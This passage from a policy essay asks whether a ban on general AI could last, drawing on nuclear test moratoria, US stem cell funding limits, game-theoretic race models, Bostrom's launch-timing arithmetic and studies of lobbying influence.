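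On 30 October 2025, about an hour before meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, President Trump announced an order to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal" basis with other countries (Axios, *U.S. will start testing nuclear bombs after three-decade hiatus, Trump says*, 2025). He gave their testing as the reason. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said he did not expect explosive tests (McKenzie, 2025). President Putin said Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

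The order drew on old suspicions. Since 2019 the State Department has accused Russia of experiments that produced a small nuclear yield, and in 2026 the US government alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020. Monitoring data on the Chinese event are inconclusive. The CTBT provides for short-notice inspections, but only after it enters into force, and the United States, China, Russia and six other countries would have to ratify it first. The treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion, so Russia and China may think it permits tiny ones. A ban on general AI that did not define "general" would invite similar accusations.

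The moratorium still holds, at least against openly declared tests. On 14 January 2026 the world passed its longest period without a known nuclear explosion since 1945 (Union of Concerned Scientists, *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, 2026). The director of the Arms Control Association said on 9 October that no state was openly violating the test-ban treaty (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). Nobody has reported an American nuclear test since. The US government has instead set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its detection of small tests (NNSA, 2026) and discussed mutual visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026).

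Stewardship money is only one reason this halt has outlasted the first. The Hoover Institution counts 1,030 tests by the United States, 715 by Russia and 45 by China, so the United States would probably learn the least from another round. Bethe's panel made much the same argument in 1958, but in 1992 there was no Soviet Union to race against. Resuming tests would also damage the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which other countries agreed to extend indefinitely in 1995 partly because the nuclear powers promised a test ban.

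A halt on general AI might have few of these favourable conditions. A country that has already carried out a thousand nuclear tests gains little from another, while the first country to build general AI might gain an enormous amount.

### What Washington and Beijing want from AI

On 13 September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was open to guardrails but thought critics were raising things that "won't happen". Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) reports that in November he said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China.

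The race argument is strong against a ban in one country. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill and China did nothing, American developers would stop while Chinese ones continued. The argument is weaker against a ban that binds both countries, because developers in both would have to stop. Trump could still object that a shared ban would waste America's lead, since a government gives up more by stopping if it expects to win.

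China has asked for international rules without offering to stop developing general AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. At home, since 2023, it has required companies to pass security assessments before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public, largely to control what the chatbots say. None of these measures limits how capable a model may become.

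Opponents of a ban also point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, in 2025 announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The roadmap is not government policy, but Beijing has great power over its technology companies and has not made Alibaba abandon it. China also has less reason than the United States to accept a permanent freeze on the most advanced chips and models, because it is behind in both. It might accept a halt more readily if it expected to lose the race, or if it came to share the fear of losing control of AI.

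### Countries that might host the banned work

If the largest countries banned general AI, companies might try to build it elsewhere. A good host would have cheap electricity, money, data centres already full of chips and a government that could decide quickly. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia fit this description best. In 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia founded a state AI company, Humain. Malaysia and Singapore also have large data centres, though they depend more on foreign companies to fill them.

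A small country could gain a great deal by hosting a banned laboratory. An income of $20 billion a year would be worth $2,000 a person to a country of 10 million, but only about $60 a person to the United States. If the work went wrong, most of the victims would live elsewhere, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would ignore most of the harm.

The host would also be easy to pressure. The Gulf states buy American chips and rely on American protection, and the United States already uses export controls to decide who gets the best chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, would deny chips to countries outside the agreement, impose sanctions if necessary, and disrupt their projects as a last resort. Such pressure would work only if the United States and China both wanted it to.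 If either secretly welcomed a foreign laboratory that it could influence, it would protect the host.

An agreement can survive even if some countries refuse to join. France and China did not sign the 1963 treaty, and each later conducted more than twenty nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never resumed their own atmospheric tests, because France and China were far behind them. A ban on general AI might be harder to sustain, because a Gulf state that took in a leading American laboratory's engineers could be as advanced as any country that had signed.

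### When stopping serves a government's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that two selfish governments may both prefer to halt work on superintelligence. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a prohibition, but whether their argument holds depends on its assumptions.

In their model, each government either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control of its system is worth 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both governments suffer a cost of C. A government that wins after racing keeps control with a probability of 85 per cent, and one that wins after pausing always does. If p is a government's chance of winning, s its chance of keeping control if it wins, and r the same chance for its rival, it expects

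p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

Take two equally capable powers and set W at 1, so that the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82 per cent in one version of the model, which assumes that capability largely determines who wins. It then expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

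This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6. Each government will therefore keep to a mutual pause if it thinks losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, with both compared to losing safely.

Pausing while the rival races is much less attractive. The rival will probably win anyway, so the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent. In the same example, the model's formulas give three outcomes:

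| Cost of losing control (C) | What each of two equal powers does | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Races, even if the other pauses | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Does whatever it expects the other to do | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Pauses, even if the other races | Safe Harmony |

Unequal powers can end up in a fourth situation, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. If the leader would win nine times out of ten, this happens when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7. The laggard has little to lose because it expects to be beaten anyway.

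Greater uncertainty about who would win makes a mutual pause easier. In another version of the model, where capability matters less to the result, two equal powers keep to a mutual pause if C is above 0.8. A smaller advantage for the winner also helps, because the powers then have less to fear from coming second.

The model's treatment of a mutual pause makes it a poor guide to a lasting ban. After both governments pause, one of them still wins the race safely, as though the pause had cost nothing. The leader with a nine-in-ten chance therefore expects 0.9 from pausing and would not race at any value of C. Under a lasting ban, nobody wins. Suppose the two powers remain equals and each gets 0.5. If the leader breaks the ban while its rival has truly stopped, it is sure to win and expects

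0.85 − 0.15C,

which is more than 0.5 unless C is above about 2.3. A permanent ban would thus need a more frightened leader than the model suggests.

The 15 per cent risk is also a problem, because Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, while the decision depends on what presidents believe. If a president thinks the dangers will not happen, C is effectively zero and the model predicts a race. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the new safety institutes as evidence that governments are becoming more worried, but most of it dates from before Trump returned to office and revoked the order.

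They also acknowledge that their model is simplified in having only two governments, each of which acts as a single person and chooses only once. More competitors would probably make a halt harder. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev was choosing alone in 1961, and an American president deciding on an AI ban would hear from Nvidia as well as from the generals. Nvidia would share in the gains from racing but suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe.

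### Inspections and the temptation to leave

In much of the range where the model allows a mutual pause, each government will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. The draft treaty is meant to replace that trust with inspection by letting the United States and China each check the other's compliance independently. Governments would have to declare their AI chips, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They would also interview researchers, because better methods could make a small, hidden cluster dangerous.

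These terms are much stricter than anything the Soviets accepted in 1961. They might also be harder to enforce than a test ban, because seismometers in other countries can record an underground explosion, while a hidden data centre can be detected mainly through its power use, purchases and staff. The draft proposes finding existing chips with the help of intelligence agencies, since each country would assume that the other was hiding some.

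Inspection does little to stop a government that withdraws openly. The draft would let countries keep their monitored data centres for permitted uses, so a government could expel the inspectors and start training a forbidden system almost at once. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay this by a decade or more, but it would also remove much of the computing power that tool AI needs, and chipmakers would fight it even harder.

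A long delay also has a military drawback. If both countries keep their data centres, the one that leaves first gains only the time its rival needs to notice and respond. If the data centres have been destroyed, a country that secretly kept 100,000 chips could be years ahead. The Soviets gained a smaller such advantage by secretly preparing to test while the Americans dismantled their test sites. The draft concedes that leaders who feared a hidden project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Kennedy was close to a similar decision in August 1961, without proof that the Soviets had cheated.

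## Patients and the limits on US funding of embryonic stem cell research

Unlike a government, which can leave a moratorium by its own decision, patients who want a restriction lifted have to persuade somebody else. Millions of them are spread across the country, and many are too ill to campaign. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) reported that many scientists hoped the cells would lead to treatments for diseases that afflicted about 128 million Americans. Olson's theory predicts that such a large group will hardly organise. Patients nevertheless built an effective lobby within months, and Congress twice voted to loosen the limits, but they lasted until a new president took office in 2009.

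### What Bush restricted

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any kind of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to replace cells that patients had lost, such as the insulin-producing cells in people with juvenile (type 1) diabetes. Researchers obtain stem cells by removing the inner cells of an embryo about a week old, which destroys the embryo. The cells can then divide indefinitely, and researchers call a population descended from one embryo a line.

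Every year since 1996, Congress has barred federal money from paying for the destruction of embryos through the Dickey amendment, a clause in the annual health spending law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. The Clinton administration planned to fund work on cells that other people had already extracted. Bush, who had campaigned against this plan, put it on hold and then announced a compromise on 9 August 2001. Federal money could support research only on cell lines that already existed on that date, and only if they came from surplus fertility-clinic embryos whose donors had consented and received no payment.

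Bush's policy made no research illegal. Private companies could still create and study new lines, as HeraldNet pointed out, and states could pay for such work. But the federal government was by far the largest funder of American medical research, and scientists who used other money to study newer lines often had to build a second laboratory to keep that work separate from their federally funded work. The permitted lines also disappointed researchers. Johnson and Williams (2008), in *Stem Cell Research*, found that 78 lines had qualified but scientists could obtain only 21. In the 2007 financial year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, spent $42 million on human embryonic stem cells, about 6 per cent of its total spending on stem cells.

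### How the patients organised

Lawrence Soler, the chief lobbyist of the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, had the disease himself. After the 2000 election, he and Tim Leshan of the American Society for Cell Biology founded the Coalition for the Advancement of Medical Research. They recruited medical schools, the biotechnology industry's trade association, and charities for Parkinson's disease and ALS, a fatal nerve disease (McGinley 2001, *Stem-Cell Research Stirs Passions On Both Sides of Political Debate*). The coalition hired a lobbyist with Republican connections, and supporters of the research sent Congress about 70,000 faxes. In June 2001, 200 children with diabetes visited lawmakers. One of them, a three-year-old from Utah, met Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican who already supported the research. Hatch then described the visit on national television.

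Founding the coalition cost its members little. Harvard gave the most of any founding member, $10,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Professor Studies Stem Cells*.

Organising patients took little effort because the charities had already overcome the free-rider problem for other purposes. Families give to a diabetes charity to pay for research, or join for advice and to meet others with the illness, and the charity can use some of their money to keep an office in Washington. Olson's doctors and farmers paid for lobbyists in much the same way. Soler therefore had to recruit perhaps a hundred organisations rather than 128 million patients. His own charity did the most work, as Olson would expect of the member with the largest stake. Scientists ranked juvenile diabetes first among the diseases that the cells might help treat, and the charity was already paying for embryonic research.

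The theory explains the organisations better than the faxes. One fax among 70,000 makes almost no difference, so a purely self-interested patient would not send it. But sending a fax takes only a few minutes, and the parent of a sick child may do it because doing nothing feels worse.

The coalition's opponents had no money at stake. Groups such as the National Right to Life Committee wanted to protect embryos, and they too already had members, offices and allies in the Republican leadership. Stem Cell Battles' *SARAH PALIN AND CHRISTOPHER REEVE*, written by a supporter of the research, counts 518 organisations in favour of loosening the limits and 17 against. The 17 had more success than their number would suggest, mainly because the president agreed with them.

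*Stem Cell Research*, a promotional account by the consultancy Convergency, credits the coalition with persuading Bush to allow some funding instead of none. The coalition probably helped. In early June 2001 its leaders heard that Bush was about to refuse all funding, and their supporters flooded the White House with calls. But polls also showed strong public support for the research, and dozens of Republican lawmakers had endorsed it. The result was still modest for patients. The Washington Post, quoted in California Healthline's *Bush OKs Partial Federal Funding for Stem Cell Research*, called the decision "essentially the most restrictive use of federal money" short of a ban.

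### California's $3 billion

The limits covered only federal money, so patients could ask a state to pay instead. In November 2004 Californians voted by 59.1 to 40.9 per cent for Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. The measure would provide an average of $295 million a year for a decade, according to California Healthline's *Approval of Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research Examined*. That was about twelve times what the NIH had spent on embryonic stem cells in the 2003 financial year, which Scientific American's *California Bets Big on Stem Cell Research* puts at less than $25 million. However, California's money could also go to research on other kinds of stem cell.

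The campaign for the measure cost $26 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). Beliefnet (2004) reported that opponents raised about $400,000, nearly half of it from one evangelical millionaire, Howard Ahmanson Jr. By these election-week figures, which may differ from the final totals, supporters had roughly 65 times as much money as their opponents.

Much of the supporters' money came from people with a personal reason to give. One donor was a home builder from Bakersfield whose daughter had developed diabetes at age five. BioEdge's *Hollywood “disease activists” campaign for stem cell funding* describes how film-industry parents of diabetic children helped the diabetes charity. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71 (2004)* also lists the venture capitalist John Doerr among the supporters.

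Parents this rich can have good reason to give even if they care only about their own child. Imagine that the campaign raised the chance of victory by 20 percentage points, and that victory made a cure in the child's lifetime 1 percentage point more likely. A parent who would pay $1 billion for the cure would then gain

20% × 1% × $1 billion = $2 million

from the campaign. Very few families have that kind of money, but disease strikes rich families as well as poor ones, so almost any large group of patients will include a few possible patrons.

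Universities also stood to gain, especially the University of California, which expected a large share of the grants. Taxpayers would repay about $6 billion including interest, or roughly $170 for each resident. A few groups would gain a lot while millions of people each paid a little, which is close to what Wilson called client politics. Oransky's *California OKs stem cell measure* found little organised opposition.

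The state agency that California's voters created to distribute the money later joined the national lobbying coalition, which by then was also following stem cell bills in 19 states, according to CIRM's *Coalition helps keep our embryonic stem cell work legal*.

### Two vetoes and a new president

The coalition persuaded Congress but not Bush. In 2005 and 2006, when Republicans controlled both houses, Congress passed a bill to fund research on newer stem cell lines, provided they came from surplus embryos at fertility clinics. Bush vetoed it, the first veto of his presidency. After Democrats won both houses, Congress passed a similar bill, and Bush vetoed it too.

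| Bill | House vote | Senate vote | Veto | Attempt to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 810 | 238–194 (May 2005) | 63–37 (July 2006) | 19 July 2006 | Failed in the House, 235–193 |
| S. 5 | 247–176 (June 2007) | 63–34 (April 2007) | 20 June 2007 | None |

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. In 2006 the House fell 51 votes short, according to Baptist Press. Judging by the votes that passed the 2007 bill, its supporters were two short in the Senate and 35 short in the House. Bush's policy stayed in force unless the president or two-thirds of each house wanted to change it, so a lobby that could win simple majorities lost to a much smaller one.

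President Obama ended the limits by executive order on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office. Supporters in Congress had reintroduced their bill in February, but it never passed and Obama did not need it. The change of president was the immediate cause, and the limits would probably have lasted longer without it. But years of campaigning had made the research popular enough for Obama to promise to fund it. His Republican opponent, John McCain, had voted for both vetoed bills in the Senate, so the limits might well have ended even if McCain had won.

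Patients won only part of what they wanted. The Dickey amendment still barred federal funding for creating new lines, and bills to write Obama's policy into law failed, so a later president could reverse it. Opponents also sued, and a court stopped the funding for about two weeks in 2010 before an appeals court let it resume. By January 2013 the NIH listed 200 lines as eligible for federal funding. The coalition closed that year after 12 years because federal funding was no longer the main issue, according to the Genetic Literacy Project.

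### Cells that did not need an embryo

While Congress and Bush were fighting over funding for embryonic stem cell research, scientists found a way to make similar cells without embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto announced that some mouse skin cells behaved like embryonic stem cells after the group added four genes that are active in early mouse embryos. In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and another in Wisconsin did the same with human skin cells.

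Some opponents of embryonic research declared that the debate was over. Many scientists disagreed, because nobody yet knew whether the new cells fully matched embryonic ones. The research groups had also used viruses to carry the genes into the cells, and these viruses could cause cancer, so doctors could not safely put the cells into patients. The scientists were right to be cautious in 2007, but further research might solve these problems, and anyone who objected to destroying embryos could now reasonably ask patients to wait.

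The substitute weakened the case for lifting the limits, but Obama still ended them 16 months after the announcement about human cells. Congress had passed both bills before that announcement, so its votes don't show whether the new cells would have changed lawmakers' minds. Perhaps the cells came too late, after the coalition had won the argument in Congress and Obama had made his promise.

Politicians on both sides understood how much a substitute could matter. In 2006 Senate Republicans paired the main bill with another that would support ways of making similar cells without destroying embryos. This companion bill passed the Senate 100–0 but failed in a House procedural vote, where most of the votes against it came from Democrats, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Bush Vetoes Bill to Loosen Policy on Stem-Cell Research*. Those Democrats may have wanted to deny Bush an excuse for his veto.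 When Bush vetoed the second bill to loosen the funding limits in June 2007, he ordered the government to support such alternatives anyway.

### What patients could get from tool AI

Supporters of a ban on general AI could copy Bush by funding a substitute, such as tool AI that designs drugs or reads scans. A patient's stake in repeal would then be how much more general AI would help than the permitted tools. If general AI would produce a cure in eight years and tools would take twelve, repeal would bring the cure four years sooner. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year has a 19 per cent chance of dying during those four years. If the tools needed only nine years, the delay would be one year and the extra risk 5 per cent.

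Nobody knows how large the real difference is. Specialised systems have already produced drugs that doctors have tested in patients. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a treatment for a deadly lung disease. The company's software had chosen the protein to target and helped design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the most successful dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the trial had only 71 patients.

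General-purpose models can help too. In 2025 Google described a system built on its Gemini model that suggested existing drugs for a form of leukaemia, some of which killed or weakened leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Scientists set the system's goal and tested its suggestions, so a ban on general AI might allow this kind of work if people approved each step. Patients would lose most from a ban if their diseases were too complicated for such tools but not for an AI that could run a whole research programme by itself.

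Patients may also overestimate how much a ban harms them. According to Reason's *142 Patient Advocacy Groups Can't Be Wrong?*, when the coalition called for an end to Bush's limits, its president said that more than 4 million Americans had died in three years from diseases that the research might help. Almost all of them would have died anyway, because no treatment could have reached millions of people in three years. Matthews and Iltis (2015), in *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy*, observe that many advocates campaigned because people had told them the research would lead to cures. More than ten years later, many of the same patients were turning to clinics that sold unproven treatments. AI companies could recruit patients with similar promises, and a ban would make those promises hard to disprove, since nobody could build the system that was supposed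 to produce the cures.

### Bostrom's argument against delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general version of the patients' case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

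His simplest model counts only people who are alive now and values every year of life equally. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it lengthens the average life when

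(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

That model compares launching now with never launching. In the next one, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Rearranging Bostrom's solution shows that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

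(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is a person's yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom mostly applies the model to the average person, but it gives very different answers for people with different life expectancies. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year:

| Years a person expects to live without superintelligence | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
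|---|---|---|
| 5 (a seriously ill patient) | 65% | None |
| 40 (the average person) | 19% | About 9 years |
| 80 (a healthy child) | 10% | About 15 years |

The patient would launch at once, while the average person would wait nine years and then accept a nearly one-in-five chance that everyone dies. Bostrom agrees that, other things equal, the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. On this reasoning, seriously ill people would be expected to oppose a ban. But the families who did most for stem cell research had children with diabetes, who could expect to live for decades and so, by the same reasoning, could wait. People with only a few years left have more reason to want an early launch, but they also have less time to build an organisation.

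Bostrom's later models allow for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. He favours quick progress until developers can build such a system, then a pause of months or a few years before full use. He does not think the models justify any particular policy, but he warns that a government moratorium could become permanent.

He also accepts a version of the substitute argument. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it anyway. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he suggests that AI short of superintelligence might bring such medicine sooner. But in his models, people who discount the future by 3 per cent a year would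 wait only somewhat longer even if death rates fell dramatically.

In the models, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence succeeds, which makes the case for hurrying look stronger than it is. Bostrom notes that new medicines usually need long trials and then more time to reach the whole world. If that took ten years, the patient in the table would have only about a 14 per cent chance of living to benefit. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but only if regulators trusted it.

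### The people who would share the risk

Bostrom's calculation already includes the danger to patients, since a catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed to the risk, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it. Haggstrom would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone's death in exchange for living to 1,000.

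The objection about consent is strong, though it does not prove that delay is right. A ban would also impose a risk on people who had not agreed to it, since some patients who would have taken the gamble would die waiting. The harms are not equal, however, because a patient who dies waiting loses a chance of a longer life, while a failed launch would also kill healthy people and prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this paper. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that supporters of delay usually consider the harm to people now alive negligible beside the benefit to those generations, an argument unlikely to persuade dying patients.

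Disease charities would find it harder to agree about general AI than about stem cells. Embryonic research did not endanger the families who campaigned for it, but a charity that campaigned to lift a ban on general AI would be asking its members to risk their lives, and some would have healthy children to think about as well as a sick one. Companies seeking repeal could still pay for the campaigns of charities that agreed to help, as they might for start-ups, and members of Congress would find it even harder to refuse a sick child than a young founder.

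## Which side usually wins, in these cases and in large studies of lobbying

The stem cell campaign went badly for the simple prediction that concentrated interests beat diffuse ones, and the other six cases gave mixed results.

| Restriction | Who wanted it gone | Who defended it | How long it lasted | What ended or saved it | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI slowdown (only proposed) | Nvidia, Meta, President Trump | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Never became binding | Congress passed nothing | Unclear, with rich companies on both sides |
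| Limits on AI chips for China | Nvidia and its trade association | Members of Congress worried about China | Since 2022 | Trump loosened them in 2025; a scandal revived them in 2026 | Yes, until the scandal |
| State AI laws | AI investors, cloud companies | State officials, unions, consumer groups | Still in force | The Senate voted 99–1 against overriding them | No |
| Ban on supersonic flight over land | Boom and a few other manufacturers | Hardly anyone by 2025 | Since 1973 | Still in force, but the government has proposed repeal | Hardly tested, because neither side was organised for decades |
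| Ban on crude oil exports | Oil producers | Four refiners, environmentalists | 1975–2015 | A bargain in a spending bill | Partly; the richer of two concentrated interests won |
| Halts to nuclear tests | Weapons laboratories, military chiefs | Presidents' science advisers, a public afraid of fallout | 1958–61, and since the early 1990s | Soviet tests ended one; money for the laboratories helped to save the other | Partly |
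| Limits on stem cell funding | Patients, scientists, universities | President Bush, anti-abortion groups | 2001–09 | A new president | No |

This table can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it covers well-known fights over restrictions that somebody badly wanted to end and leaves out restrictions that nobody challenged. Even a fair sample of seven would reveal little. If industries won half of all such fights, almost half of such samples would show them winning either five or more or two or fewer.

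The cases suggest that heads of government matter a great deal. Trump allowed the chip sales and ordered the repeal of the supersonic ban, Khrushchev ended the first halt to nuclear tests, and Obama lifted the stem cell limits. Only the oil producers got what they wanted through a vote in Congress, and they needed Obama's signature.

### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted to study more than famous fights for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2008), so they drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees social workers receive for treating nursing home patients. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and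 followed every issue for about four years.

| Result | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Money was a poor predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 per cent of the issues where the researchers could compare the sides, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47 per cent, both close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. According to the synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

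One reason is that rich groups attract rich opponents. Coalitions also mix rich and poor members, who all win or lose together. As a result, one side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. On seven of these, the richer side was defending existing policy, and it succeeded six times. On the other 12, the richer side wanted change, and policy changed five times. That is 42 per cent, about the same rate as for all 98 issues. A large advantage therefore seems to have helped defenders more than challengers, although these numbers are very small.

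Money matters somewhat more in a statistical model that also includes each side's allies and opponents. Challengers at the 20th percentile in resources relative to their opponents had an estimated 17 per cent chance of changing policy within two years, compared with 32 per cent for those at the 80th percentile. For defenders, the chance of preventing change rose from 76 to 94 per cent between the same percentiles. After four years, the advantage of greater resources had disappeared for challengers and weakened for defenders.

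The president's administration made a bigger difference. When it wanted change, the chance that a policy would survive two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent. When it defended the policy, challengers' chance of success fell from 24 to 6 per cent. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, which would exaggerate their influence. Even so, the result agrees with the seven cases. It suggests that the survival of a ban on general AI would depend more on who is president than on the size of Nvidia's lobbying budget, although Nvidia would spend much of that budget, and its chief executive's time, on lobbying the president.

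Citizen groups did better than Olson's theory would suggest. On 16 issues, businesses alone faced coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations, and the businesses won nine and lost seven. Unions did much worse, losing nine of the 11 issues on which they opposed businesses.

These results are hard to apply to AI mainly because most of the 98 issues were small. Companies that stood to gain tens of billions of dollars a year from repeal could outspend the non-profits defending a ban by a margin the researchers rarely saw. But they would be trying to change a policy, where extra money seems to have helped least.

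### Do politicians listen only to the rich?

A better-known study seems to contradict these findings. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change. They checked whether the government made each change within four years, and estimated how much the outcome depended on the opinions of different groups. The estimated influence was 0.76 for people at the 90th percentile of income, 0.56 for interest groups, and 0.03 for people on middle incomes. Some journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy.

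Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, objects that the method cannot reliably separate the two income groups, because they mostly want the same things. The correlation between their opinions was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for errors in the surveys. When Bashir simulated a political system in which middle-income citizens had an influence of about 0.4, the method still estimated it at essentially zero in more than a fifth of the trials. Gilens disputed the simulation in a published reply. A simpler comparison, which does not depend on the simulation, found that when majorities of the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and people on middle incomes 47 per cent.

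Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, finds a different mistake in Gilens's earlier work and in studies that copied it. These studies looked only at policies on which income groups disagreed. Suppose politicians care equally about rich and poor, so that a policy's chance of passing is the average of its support in the two groups. A policy liked by 25 per cent of the poor and 75 per cent of the rich then has a 50 per cent chance, and so does one liked by 75 per cent of the poor and 25 per cent of the rich. A researcher who compared only these two policies would see support among the poor triple with no effect on the result, and would wrongly conclude that politicians ignored the poor. Including policies that both groups like or both dislike would reveal the mistake.

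The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated...”?* (2026), doubts that the correction changes the political picture much, since it still seems to him that "rich people rule". Enns replied that we cannot learn about the super-rich from a study of the 90th percentile. The critiques of Gilens and Page greatly weaken the claim that ordinary citizens have no influence, but they do not show that billionaires have little influence.

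Gilens argued that the affluent were twice as likely as people on middle incomes to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this result came from 5.1 per cent of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 policies between 1981 and 2004. His findings are reassuring about American democracy in general, but less so about a ban on general AI, which would be a single policy and could easily be one of the exceptions.

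The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests how a few interests can often get the policies they want even though extra money seldom changes the result. Groups that have already won favourable policies spend heavily to keep them, and policy stays the same. AI companies are in this position now, because no law stops them from building general AI. If a ban passed, they would have to change policy instead of defending it.

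### Why public attention changes the odds

Companies may do better when few people are watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Most voters find these rules boring, so politicians largely left them to the people who understood them, mainly managers. In Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, managers wanted to keep their protection from takeovers and mostly kept it. In France, the managers of large companies had come to accept takeovers, and protection declined. Executive pay is different because it makes voters angry. When voters are watching, a politician gains less and risks more by deferring to a company's experts.

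This fits both the fight over state AI laws and the chip limits, which Nvidia had more success loosening before the spying scandal than after it.

Among the 98 issues, policy changed within four years on 33 per cent of those that received little or moderate attention and on 56 per cent of those that received a lot. But the relationship between attention and change was not statistically significant, and the figures don't measure whether business won. Attention might therefore make a ban less stable while improving the odds of the citizens who defend it. These citizens would benefit most if they used the attention to strengthen the ban, as Congress is now trying to strengthen the chip limits.

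Baumgartner and Leech found that the busiest 5 per cent of issues attracted more than 45 per cent of all lobbying, while the least busy half attracted less than 3 per cent. A bill to repeal a ban on general AI would be among the busiest, but a change in how an agency counts computation might not be. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that business often succeeded when it lobbied without opposition on the 98 issues. Citizen groups without opponents usually got nothing, because policymakers ignored them. Defenders of a ban would therefore need to keep paying people to read the technical rules after the public had lost interest.

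### How large groups win

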